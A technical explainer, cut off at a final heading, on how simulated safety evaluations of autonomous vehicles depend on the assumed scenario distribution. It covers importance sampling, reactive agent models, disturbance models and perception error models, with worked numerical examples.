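# How Safety Evaluations of Learned Autonomous Systems Depend on the Assumed Distribution of Test Scenarios

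## Why a risk estimate depends on the scenarios assumed

A simulated safety evaluation estimates how often an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot would fail in use by running it through many computer-simulated situations. Engineers use simulation because serious accidents are rare. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) report in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that American drivers covered 99 million miles per fatal crash in 2013, so a test fleet would have to drive for a very long time before its crash record was informative. Simulation is needed even more for a learned autonomous system, one whose perception or control was trained on data, because nobody can tell from its code where it will fail.

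A statistical model usually generates the test situations and determines how often the simulated car meets heavy traffic, a short gap or a wet road. Two evaluators who test identical software with different statistical models can therefore report quite different risks, even if both calculate correctly.

Suppose a self-driving car is keeping its lane on a motorway when a vehicle from the next lane moves in front of it. The car is the system under test. A scenario is one such encounter, from the moment the other vehicle crosses the lane marking until the danger has passed. For a first analysis, it is enough to describe the scenario by the other vehicle's speed, the gap it leaves, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). We write $x$ for these three numbers together. A fuller description would add the road layout and whatever changes during the encounter; an introduction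 to the field from the Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate, for instance dry motorways in daylight. It determines which scenarios count but not how common they are, and it may include both a cut-in at 60 metres and a cut-in at 6 metres. The frequencies come from the scenario distribution, written $p(x)$, which gives a probability to every scenario that the generating model can produce. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) represents two operating domains as two probability distributions over the same space of scenarios, because a system's chance of failing depends on how often it meets each scenario. The same car then has a separate failure probability for each domain.

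Zhao and colleagues built $p(x)$ for cut-ins from 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles, recorded by instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In about 174,000 of these, the gap was closing. To generate a new cut-in, the model draws a speed from the recorded speeds, then the reciprocal of the gap from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, then the reciprocal of the time to collision from an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the speed. Taking reciprocals puts the dangerous cut-ins in the tails, where the recordings are fewest and the choice of distribution matters most. The resulting model describes the cut-ins that human drivers met around one American city.

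### Failure probability, exposure and risk

Let $F$ be the set of scenarios in which the system under test fails. The failure probability is the share of the scenario distribution that falls inside it:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(x)\,dx$$

In this formula, the car's design affects only $F$, and the assumed driving environment affects only $p(x)$. Better brakes shrink $F$. Moving the car to a city with more aggressive drivers doesn't change $F$, but it makes a scenario in $F$ more likely.

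A simple braking controller shows what $F$ can look like. Suppose the other vehicle holds its speed, and the car closes on it at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $\tau$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$. The car hits the other vehicle if the gap is shorter than $v\tau + v^2/(2a)$, which is 11.25 metres for a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared. On a plot of gap against closing speed, $F$ is the region below this curve, and the failure probability is the probability that $p(x)$ assigns to that region.

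The evaluator also chooses what counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues ran the analysis for conflicts (the car comes too close), crashes, and crashes that cause at least moderate injury, and each definition gives its own $F$.

$P_{\text{fail}}$ is a chance per scenario. To get a risk per kilometre or per hour, an evaluator multiplies it by the exposure, meaning how often that type of scenario occurs:

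$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times P_{\text{fail}}$$

In the Michigan data, a closing cut-in occurred once every 7.64 miles. The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, and the emergency braking was approximated from track tests of a 2011 Volvo. The number of miles that Zhao and colleagues say an ordinary simulation would need to pin down the car's crash rate implies roughly 7 crashes per million closing cut-ins, or about one crash in 1.1 million miles. If cut-ins had been twice as frequent, the crash rate per mile would have doubled. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), in discussing how component failure rates relate to hazards, notes that a full safety case also needs severity.

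When a car meets several types of scenario, its overall risk is the sum, over all types, of its failure rate times the share of distance it drives in that type. The mix of scenarios can affect this total more than any change engineers make to the car. In an invented example, a system fails once per million kilometres on motorways and 50 times per million kilometres at junctions. If it drives 95 per cent of its distance on motorways and the rest at junctions, it averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 failures per million kilometres. If the motorway share drops to 80 per cent, the same system averages 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 50 = 10.8, about three times as many.

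The assumed scenarios can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system B fails 3 times per million kilometres on motorways and 20 times at junctions.

| Motorway / junction share of distance | System A, failures per million km | System B, failures per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 3.45 | 3.85 |
| 80 / 20 | 10.8 | 6.4 |

Car A is safer under the first mix and clearly more dangerous under the second. The two cars are equally safe when junctions make up 6.25 per cent of the distance, so a buyer who does not know the junction share to within a few points cannot tell which to prefer.

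### The operational profile

Software engineers met this problem well before self-driving cars. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as its inputs together with their relative frequencies in use. The failure rate in the laboratory should match the later rate in the field only if testers pick test cases in proportion to those frequencies. When a customer tests a supplier's software before accepting it, Musa and Ackerman have the two parties agree on the profile first. This is sensible, since a supplier who chose the profile alone could favor inputs on which the software rarely fails.

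Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

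An evaluator could try to avoid assuming a distribution in two ways, but both have problems. The first is to require that the car never fail. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, reject this because other drivers can crash into any car, however well it drives, and excluding crashes that aren't the car's fault soon becomes a matter of opinion. For example, people may disagree about whether it is correct to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The second is to use a fixed list of tests, as consumer crash-avoidance ratings do. These tests are quick and repeatable, but Zhao and colleagues object that manufacturers can tune a car to the list and that its relation to real traffic is unclear. A pass rate over a fixed list is also still an average under a distribution, one that gives each listed test the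 same weight and all other scenarios none.

### Estimating a small probability

Nobody can solve the integral for $P_{\text{fail}}$ on paper when the system is a black box, that is, when the evaluator can run it but cannot reason about its insides. Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates it by drawing $N$ scenarios from $p(x)$, running each one and counting failures:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}, \qquad x_i \sim p$$

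The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. The method is unbiased but slow. O'Kelly and colleagues show that it needs about $1/(P_{\text{fail}}\,\epsilon^2)$ runs for a relative error of $\epsilon$. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of 0.001, which is a high failure rate for a car, with a relative error of 1 per cent takes ten million samples.

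Importance sampling gets round this by drawing scenarios from a different distribution $q(x)$, the proposal, which produces dangerous cases more often, and then correcting for the distortion. The correction is the likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, which measures how much more probable the scenario is under the assumed distribution than under the proposal:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

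In a simplified example, one cut-in in a thousand leaves a short gap, the car crashes in 2 per cent of those, and it never crashes after a long gap. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 in a million, so 10,000 runs of plain Monte Carlo would produce 0.2 crashes on average. If the proposal distribution makes half of all cut-ins short, 10,000 runs give about 5,000 short gaps and 100 crashes. Each crash has a likelihood ratio of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 20 in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 10,000 runs with this proposal and about 5 million with plain Monte Carlo.

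The assumed distribution $p(x)$ is the numerator of each of those weights. If short gaps actually make up three in a thousand cut-ins, each weight should have been 0.006, and the same hundred simulated crashes would have given an estimate of 60 in a million. Importance sampling corrects the bias that the proposal distribution introduces but not errors in $p(x)$. The confidence interval reflects only sampling noise, so it can be narrow even when $p(x)$ is wrong.

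Zhao and colleagues report that 4,020 simulated miles could replace 47.1 million miles of ordinary driving in estimating crash risk, a factor of nearly 12,000. Much of that reduction comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between cut-ins. For conflicts, where they report the number of simulated cut-ins needed with and without importance sampling, the method reduced it from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. O'Kelly and colleagues, whose simulator ran a whole learned driving system on a multi-lane highway, report that evaluation was 2 to 20 times faster than with plain Monte Carlo.

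The proposal distribution must be able to produce every failing scenario that $p(x)$ can produce. The ideal proposal would be $p(x)$ restricted to $F$ and rescaled. Every draw from it would be a failure with a likelihood ratio of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the exact failure probability. Building it requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so practical methods approximate the ideal proposal step by step.

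### Three validation tasks

An evaluator may use a simulator for more than estimating the failure probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) divides safety validation into three tasks, each of which uses $p(x)$ differently.

- Falsification looks for any scenario in which the system fails: find $x$ such that $x \in F$. It does not use $p(x)$ at all. A cut-in 3 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 metres per second is a valid answer, even if no driver has ever attempted it.
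- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing scenario with the highest probability: maximise $p(x)$ subject to $x \in F$. Here $p(x)$ only has to rank the failures correctly. If it were wrong by the same factor everywhere in $F$, the answer would stand.
- Failure probability estimation needs the actual amount of probability inside $F$, so any error there passes directly into the result.

In the toy example, raising the frequency of short gaps from one to three in a thousand triples the failure probability but does not change the result of falsification or the most likely failure. An evaluator who distrusts the scenario distribution can therefore still rely on the failures that a search has found, while treating the estimated failure probability with more caution.

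The main reason to rank failures by likelihood is to make better use of a testing budget. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers of neural networks who ignore the operational profile tend to spend their budget on failures that users will hardly ever meet, and that fixing these does little for reliability in use. This argument holds if the profile is accurate, but a failure to which $p(x)$ wrongly assigns negligible probability will drop off the list. It is therefore worth keeping search algorithms that look for failures regardless of likelihood.

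### What learning adds

For the braking controller above, an engineer can derive the curve that bounds $F$ and check a few points on either side, but this is not possible for a learned system. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some stress has grown too large, so success at two neighbouring inputs does not guarantee success at an input between them. For a trained perception system, the failing region may include the expected short gaps as well as, for example, an isolated set of cut-ins at a normally safe 40 metres, in which the camera fails to recognise a half-empty car transporter in heavy spray.

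Importance sampling is harder when $F$ is scattered. Corso and colleagues describe a technique that places the proposal at the edge of the failing region. It works well if the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failures passes only through failures, but they note that this is unlikely in practice. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) likewise finds that efficient estimation often needs a proposal with several peaks, one for each cluster of failures.

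If the car in the toy cut-in example also has a flaw of this sort, and crashes in 50 of every million long-gap cut-ins, the true failure probability is about 70 in a million, mostly from long gaps. The earlier proposal still sends 5,000 of its 10,000 runs to long gaps, where the expected number of crashes is 0.25. More than three times in four, those runs will produce no crashes, and the evaluator will report an estimate near 20 in a million with a misleadingly narrow interval. In the remaining cases, at least one crash occurs with a likelihood ratio of about 2, and the estimate jumps to over 200 in a million. The method is unbiased over many repetitions, but a single evaluation can be far off. The problem is worse in real scenarios, where disturbances occur at every instant of an encounter. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance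 Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that earlier importance-sampling methods do not scale to long sequences of this kind.

One response is to map $F$ piece by piece. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide a neural network's input space into small cells, estimate how robustly it classifies within each, and add up the results weighted by the operational profile. This computes the failure integral as a sum, but they demonstrated it only on simplified cases, and the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of inputs. O'Kelly and colleagues instead run the complete system, perception included, as a black box, so they don't need to know the shape of $F$ in advance. They do need $p(x)$, and they state that the resulting probability is meaningful only to the extent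 that data can supply that distribution. Their data came from public video of highway traffic, which records how people drive but provides no evidence of how they behave around an autonomous car.

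## Specifying the environment's geometry, the other agents and the disturbances

To turn recordings of human driving into a scenario distribution, someone has to write or train a scenario generator, a program that produces scenarios. It has three parts: the environment geometry (the lanes, walls, obstacles and sight lines that stay fixed during a scenario), the behaviour of the other agents, and the disturbance model, which gives the probabilities of changes such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or missed detections.

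The choices made for the geometry, other agents and disturbances affect how often a dangerous scenario occurs and whether it can occur at all. If a generator gives a scenario zero probability, plain simulation never draws it. Importance sampling may draw it, but its likelihood ratio is zero, so any failure in it adds nothing to the estimated risk.

### Environment geometry

The simplest way to specify geometry is to describe a type of road with a few parameters and draw their values from stated ranges. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, found that earlier reviews most often classify scenarios as functional, logical or concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a stopped car beyond a bend". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a bend radius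 between 120 and 500 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value so a simulator can run it. To estimate a failure probability, the evaluator must also specify how likely each value in a range is.

The limits set on a road parameter can decide whether an evaluation finds a crash. Suppose a wall runs along the inside of a bend, at a distance $m$ of 2 metres from the centre of the lane. On a bend of radius $R$, the car can see about $\sqrt{8Rm}$ metres along its lane. At 16 metres per second, with a reaction delay of half a second and wet-road braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. It can see that far when the radius is 100 metres, so on any tighter bend it may hit a car that has stopped just out of sight. A generator that draws radii between 120 and 500 metres never produces this crash. If the lower limit is 60 metres instead and radii are drawn uniformly, 9 per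 cent of the bends have a radius below 100 metres. Only measurements of real bends in the operational design domain can show which range is right.

Drawing each parameter independently can inflate the estimated crash rate. The samples can include roads that no road authority would build, such as a tight bend with a motorway speed limit, and any crashes there count towards the estimate.

Replaying recorded maps avoids invented roads but excludes every place the recording vehicles did not visit. In *Scenario Dreamer*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2025) report that GPUDrive and Waymax, two public simulators built on driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo, cover only 1,750 kilometres of distinct road, while an average person drives nearly 22,000 kilometres a year. The recordings typically last less than 30 seconds. GPUDrive also filters out scenes with traffic lights because the data lack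 the state of each light, so an evaluation gives junctions with traffic lights a probability of zero. Each recording carries the same weight, as in a fixed list of tests, so the mix of roads depends on where the recording fleet drove.

A learned generator tries to produce new layouts that resemble the recorded ones. Rowe and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into a new example. Theirs produces a set of lane centrelines, the connections between them, and a box for each road user with its position, speed, heading, size and type. It draws the number of objects $N_o$ and lanes $N_l$ first:

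$$\tilde p(\text{scene}) = \sum_{N_o,\,N_l} p_\theta(\text{scene} \mid N_o, N_l)\; p(N_o, N_l)$$

The distribution of the counts, $p(N_o, N_l)$, comes from the training data, and the network supplies $p_\theta$, the distribution of layouts given those counts. A user can also set the counts by hand to get denser traffic, but the scenes then no longer occur with their natural frequencies.

The generated area is 64 metres square with the car at its centre, and the model extends the road by generating another 32 metres ahead that fits the existing scene. It does not generate road edges or crosswalks, so the wall on the inside of the bend cannot appear, and neither can any failure that depends on it. Some generated scenes are also unusable because road users collide in them. In newly generated scenes, the larger version of the model had a collision rate of 9.3 per cent when trained on one dataset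 and 4.8 per cent when trained on another. Discarding the unusable scenes changes the distribution again, probably by reducing the share of crowded scenes.

Rowe and colleagues then tested a driving planner, trained by reinforcement learning on 100 recorded scenes, on the generated roads. It collided on 33.8 per cent of routes averaging 55 metres and on 52.8 per cent of 100-metre routes. They take this as evidence that longer environments are more challenging, but a constant risk per metre would produce the same increase, since $1 - (1-0.338)^{100/55}$ is also 52.8 per cent. The planner apparently collided on more of the longer routes only because it drove farther.

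### World models that generate the camera images

The generators described so far produce a layout of the scene, which is enough to test a planner that receives a list of objects. A system that drives from camera images also needs images. One solution is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from the car's new position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) notes that when the camera moves far from the path of the original recording, the rendered images show blur, ghosting and missing regions.

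World models generate the images instead. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) describes them as learning compact representations of interactive environments. NVIDIA's model produces each new block of video from a first frame, a memory of earlier frames, a text prompt that gives the weather and lighting, and a simplified drawing of the lanes and the boxes around road users. The simulator works in a closed loop, in which the car chooses an action, the simulator updates the drawing to match, and the world model turns the drawing into the car's next camera frames.

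The lanes and the paths of the other agents come from outside the model, for example from recordings, and the user chooses the weather through the prompt. A world model of this kind supplies a distribution of images for a given layout, but the evaluator must still supply the probabilities of the layouts and the weather. The evaluator cannot take these probabilities from the training data, because NVIDIA's engineers removed repetitive clips, such as straight motorway driving, and gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and pedestrians. This is a sensible way to teach a model to generate snow, but it makes snow more common in the training data than on the road.

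The conditioning also limits which objects can appear. NVIDIA's engineers found that when they painted an unusual object into the first frame without adding a box for it to the drawing, the video often became inconsistent because the two inputs conflicted. They trained a variant on drawings with some boxes randomly deleted, and it learned to keep such objects in the scene.

The four-camera version generates frames in blocks of 16, and the car and the other agents must follow their planned paths until each block ends. At 30 frames per second a block lasts 0.53 seconds, so a car moving at 16 metres per second travels 8.5 metres before it can respond to anything new. A system that reacts faster than this in reality will look more dangerous in simulation than it is.

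When a planner fails in a generated video, the cause may be the planner or the generated images. *RECAST* (2026) tested one unchanged planner against another vehicle that cut in, approached head-on or stood still, and the outcomes differed with the method used to draw that vehicle. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks for this problem. The recorded human drive completed all 90 test events inside the world model, and the planner made the same decision to go or stop on 99.0 per cent of frames whether it received the original image or the simulated one. Both checks follow the recorded drive, so they do not cover the images that a planner receives after choosing a different path. *HelloWorld* (2026) identifies this situation as a central difficulty, because the planner then acts on generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output. The review *From Generation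 to Simulation* (2026) questions whether better video quality makes a better simulator.

Companies already use such models to test their own software. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes feeding generated views into the carmaker's driving system in a closed loop. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) lists the Waymo World Model and GAIA-3 as closed-source, so an outside reviewer would have to ask their owners which scenarios these systems can produce.

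### Other agents

The quickest way to simulate the other road users is to replay their recorded paths regardless of what the car under test does. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark for driving planners, reports that replay recreates the recorded data almost perfectly, but that a closed-loop simulation quickly diverges once the planner acts differently from the recorded driver.

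Suppose a recording shows a car driving at 15 metres per second with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. In simulation, the car under test replaces the front car and drives at 12 metres per second. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 3 metres per second and hits the car under test after 10 seconds. Almost any real driver would have slowed down. The evaluator counts a crash but learns only that the car under test drives more slowly than the person in the recording did.

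Replay can also hide failures. *SimNet* (2021) evaluated a learned planner against replayed agents and against learned agents that react. Both methods found two front collisions, and the rear collisions that appeared under replay disappeared with reactive agents. However, the reactive simulation found more cases in which the planner was too passive. At some junctions, the planner had learned to wait for the car behind to move slightly before setting off. In the recordings, the car behind always moved because the human driver in front had set off. A reactive car behind waits for the car in front, so neither moved. The planner had learned to treat an effect of setting off as a cue to set off, and replay could not reveal this because the recorded car behind moves whatever the planner does.

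Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, tested replay on 2,636 recorded scenes by giving the autonomous car a new path that differed from the recorded one in direction, lateral position or speed. When they replayed the other agents' recorded motion, at least one agent collided with the car in 83 per cent of the scenes. They deliberately selected paths that would conflict with the recorded traffic, so this figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in an ordinary evaluation. But it shows that replay gives meaningless results in close interactions, which are the ones that matter for safety.

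#### Drivers that follow a rule

A rule-based driver computes its acceleration from the traffic around it. The nuPlan benchmark uses the Intelligent Driver Model for its reactive vehicles. In its standard form, a driver at speed $v$, with a gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and a closing speed $\Delta v$, accelerates at

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

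Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $T$ the preferred time gap, $s_0$ the minimum gap, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable deceleration. The driver wants a gap of $s^*$ and brakes when the real gap is much smaller. With $v_0$ = 20 metres per second, $T$ = 1.5 seconds, $s_0$ = 2 metres, $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 2 metres per second squared, the following car in the example above holds a nearly steady speed at a gap of 30 metres. When the car ahead slows to 12 metres per second, the following car brakes at about 1.1 metres per second squared and the crash no longer happens.

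These drivers always notice the car ahead and brake for it. The basic rule has no term for a driver who looks at a phone, misjudges a gap or changes lane without checking, so crashes that begin with another person's mistake become rare or impossible. The benchmark does not apply the rule to pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. They follow their recorded paths instead, so a pedestrian who would have stopped at the kerb still walks into the road.

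#### Agents that learned from recordings

A learned agent model predicts how people would move next, given the map and the recent positions of everyone in the scene. Many current models work like language models, in that they divide movement into a vocabulary of short motions and predict one motion at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested several on their altered scenes and compared the results with those from the usual benchmark set-up, in which the same model also drives the autonomous car. The table gives the average number of agents per scene that are at fault in a collision with the car.

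| Agents | Car follows its own altered path | Model also drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | 0.98 | – |
| MTR (predicts motion in one pass) | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.228 | 0.082 |
| SMART (next motion) | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| CATK (next motion, retrained in closed loop) | 0.143 | 0.010 |

Learned agents are far better than replay, but SMART's collisions still rise elevenfold when it no longer controls the car. A model that controls all the agents, including the car, can coordinate them to avoid a crash. Without control of the car, it has to respond to driving that may not resemble anything in its training data. CATK scored better than SMART on realism, measured as similarity to the recordings, but was no better at reacting.

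Zhang and colleagues chose only conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid, so a learned agent that still hits the car in about one hard scene out of seven is probably worse than a person at avoiding collisions. Evaluations that use such agents may overstate the risk from other drivers, while those that use rule-based drivers may understate it. *ReactSim-Bench* tests how agents respond to a car on a fixed path, so it doesn't measure how large either error would be in an ordinary evaluation, where the car under test also reacts.

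Rowe and colleagues tested their planner on the same recorded roads with replayed agents and with learned, reactive ones. It collided on 29.3 per cent of routes with the replayed agents and 35.7 per cent with the learned ones. Changing only the agents therefore raised the collision rate by more than a fifth, which is a substantial difference for an estimate of risk, although Rowe and colleagues describe the effect on the planner as marginal and take it as a sign that the learned agents are realistic.

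Their agent model also has a setting for aggressiveness. The model predicts a score $G$ for each agent's next two seconds, which falls if the agent hits the car under test, and then picks actions that fit the score. Rowe and colleagues adjust the predicted distribution of scores by a technique called exponential tilting, whose general form is

$$p_\kappa(G) \propto p(G)\,e^{\kappa G}$$

The agents drive better than in the recordings when $\kappa$ is positive and become adversarial when it is negative. Moving from positive to negative tilting raised the collision rate on 100-metre generated routes from 52.8 to 59.0 per cent. Neither figure estimates the risk in natural traffic, because the agents were made to drive better or worse than real drivers. To estimate that risk, an evaluator has to set $\kappa$ to zero or weight each run by its likelihood ratio.

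Some developers combine the approaches. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used a learned model to control half of the agents and replayed the rest. This mixture gave the most robust results, measured by the planner's collisions, across the planning frequencies tested. Mixing is reasonable for training a planner, which was the paper's aim, but in a safety evaluation the replayed agents would still produce false rear collisions.

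With reactive agents, the evaluator cannot list the scenarios and their probabilities before the test. The other drivers respond to the car, so two cars tested in the same simulator meet different traffic. The evaluator instead specifies a rule that gives the probability of each possible next event in the current situation. Disturbance models take the same form.

### A disturbance model that depends on the state

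Let $s_t$ be the state of the simulation at time step $t$, including the position and speed of every agent. Let $x_t$ now stand for the disturbance at that step rather than for a whole scenario. The disturbance model $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each disturbance in that state. For example, a missed detection might be more likely at long range, and a strong gust more likely on a bridge.

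Delecki and colleagues use this model to give a probability to a complete trajectory $\tau$, the full record of one simulated run over $T$ steps:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t)\; O_t\, A_t\, M_t$$

The run begins in a state drawn from $p(s_1)$, which contains the geometry and the starting positions. At every step the simulator draws a disturbance $x_t$ with probability $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ and produces a sensor reading, which has probability $O_t$ given the state and the disturbance. The system under test then chooses an action, with probability $A_t$ given that reading, and everything moves to the next state, with probability $M_t$ given the current state and the action. The disturbance can also alter the action and the movement. The probability of the run is the product of these probabilities. If the sensors, the system and the physics involve no other randomness, $O_t$,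 $A_t$ and $M_t$ equal one for any run that can happen, and the probability is $p(s_1)$ times the product of the $d(x_t \mid s_t)$.

Ignoring the dependence on $s_t$ can make the estimated probability of repeated misses too low or too high. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 30 per cent of frames beyond 40 metres and 5 per cent within 40 metres. Assume for now that, at a given distance, each miss is independent of the last. The probability of missing the pedestrian at 50, 45 and 35 metres is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0045, but a model with a constant miss rate of 10 per cent gives 0.001, which is too low. For three misses at 30, 20 and 10 metres, where they are most dangerous, the probability is 0.000125, so the constant model's 0.001 is eight times too high.

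Whether to treat another agent's behavior as a disturbance is partly a matter of convenience. In one of the four problems that Delecki and colleagues study, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's estimates of the pedestrian's position and speed. In another, an aircraft tries to avoid a collision, and the disturbance is the other aircraft's vertical rate, while an encounter model supplies its starting state. In the other two problems, the disturbances are torque on a balancing pendulum and errors in an F-16's measured orientation and rotation.

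Engineers usually build the disturbance model $d(x \mid s)$ from real-world data or expert knowledge. Small errors in it can multiply over the steps of a run. The crosswalk problem has 100 steps, and if the model overstated the probability of the disturbance by 10 per cent at every step of a failing run, it would overstate the probability of that run by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. If the error affected only five steps, the factor would be about 1.6. The model also assigns probabilities to extreme disturbances that nobody has recorded, and those probabilities depend on the shape assumed for its tails.

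### Perception error models

To test a whole driving system, an evaluator needs to know how its perception will err. Simulating the sensors physically and running the real perception software on the result takes a great deal of computing, which *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives as a reason to model the errors directly. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define a perception error model as a function that receives the true objects $\mathcal{W}$ around the car and returns the objects as the car would perceive them:

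$$\text{PEM}(\mathcal{W}) \approx \tilde{\mathcal{W}} = \mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E}$$

The driving software then plans from $\tilde{\mathcal{W}}$ as if it came from real sensors, and the error $\mathcal{E}$ plays the part of the disturbance.

To fit such a model, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each and compared its output with human-checked annotations. They divided the space around the car into cells, using sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of object visibility within each cell. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated the distribution of position errors and the probabilities that the software detects an object in the next frame, given whether it detected the object in the current one. Each combination has seven parameters,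 or 336 per ring, so they smoothed the estimates across neighbouring cells to cope with sparse data.

They then simulated a jaywalking pedestrian, a slower vehicle ahead, and both together, with 500 runs for each combination of scenario and sensors. Any approach closer than 1 metre counted as a collision. The car with only a front camera failed in 99.2 per cent of runs with the pedestrian, 61.6 per cent with the vehicle and 59.0 per cent with both. The cars with lidar, or with all sensors combined, never failed. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other set-ups did, but it failed because it placed the pedestrian in the wrong position. A disturbance model that included only missed detections would not have revealed this problem.

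Piazzoni and colleagues' perception error model also excludes some failures. It starts from the real objects and determines whether the car perceives each one. It never adds an object that isn't there, so the results cannot include a car braking hard for a phantom obstacle. Because it treats objects one at a time, it cannot represent low sun that blinds the camera to a whole group of pedestrians at once. Piazzoni and colleagues hold that a perception error model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with its real perception system. Proper validation of a model fitted to real data would therefore need physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they regard it as arguably less effective.

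### Missed detections that follow one another

Missing a pedestrian in a single frame is usually harmless, because the car detects them a moment later. Piazzoni and colleagues note that long intervals without a detection are a greater safety concern than sporadic misses, so their model makes each detection depend on the previous one.

Suppose a car crashes if it misses a pedestrian in five frames in a row, and it misses 10 per cent of frames on average. If the misses are independent, the probability for a given set of five frames is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, because whatever hid the pedestrian is usually still there in the next frame. The first miss has probability 0.1 and each of the next four has probability 0.9, so the result is

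$$0.1 \times 0.9^4 = 0.066$$

or 6.6 per cent, more than 6,000 times as high. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, provided that a miss follows a detection with probability 1/90: the share of missed frames is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.1. The chance of five misses depends almost entirely on this persistence.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average miss rate | Probability of five misses in a row |
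|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 10% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6% |

In a ten-second approach at ten frames per second, the probability of at least one run of five or more consecutive misses is about 0.09 per cent if misses are independent and about 53 per cent if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. Comparing the two perception systems by detection rate alone would not reveal this difference, because their rates are identical.

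The disturbance model $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ can represent this persistence only if the state records whether the car missed the pedestrian in the previous frame. If the state contains only positions and speeds, the model treats misses at a given distance as independent. The right persistence value also depends on the length of a time step. The annotations that Piazzoni and colleagues used come twice a second, so a persistence of 0.9 fitted to them would give runs of misses that last 5 seconds on average. In a simulator running at ten frames per second, the same value would give runs that average only 1 second.

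Some causes of missed detections do not fade over time. If a detector never recognises one pedestrian in ten because of the colour of their clothing and always recognises the others, its miss rate is again 10 per cent, but the chance of five or even fifty misses in a row is also 10 per cent. Piazzoni and colleagues list colour and material among the factors that affect detection, but their model depends only on an object's position and visibility. It would spread this pedestrian's misses over everyone in the same zone, so the simulated car would sooner or later detect a person whom the real car would never detect.

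## Fitting the distribution to limited data

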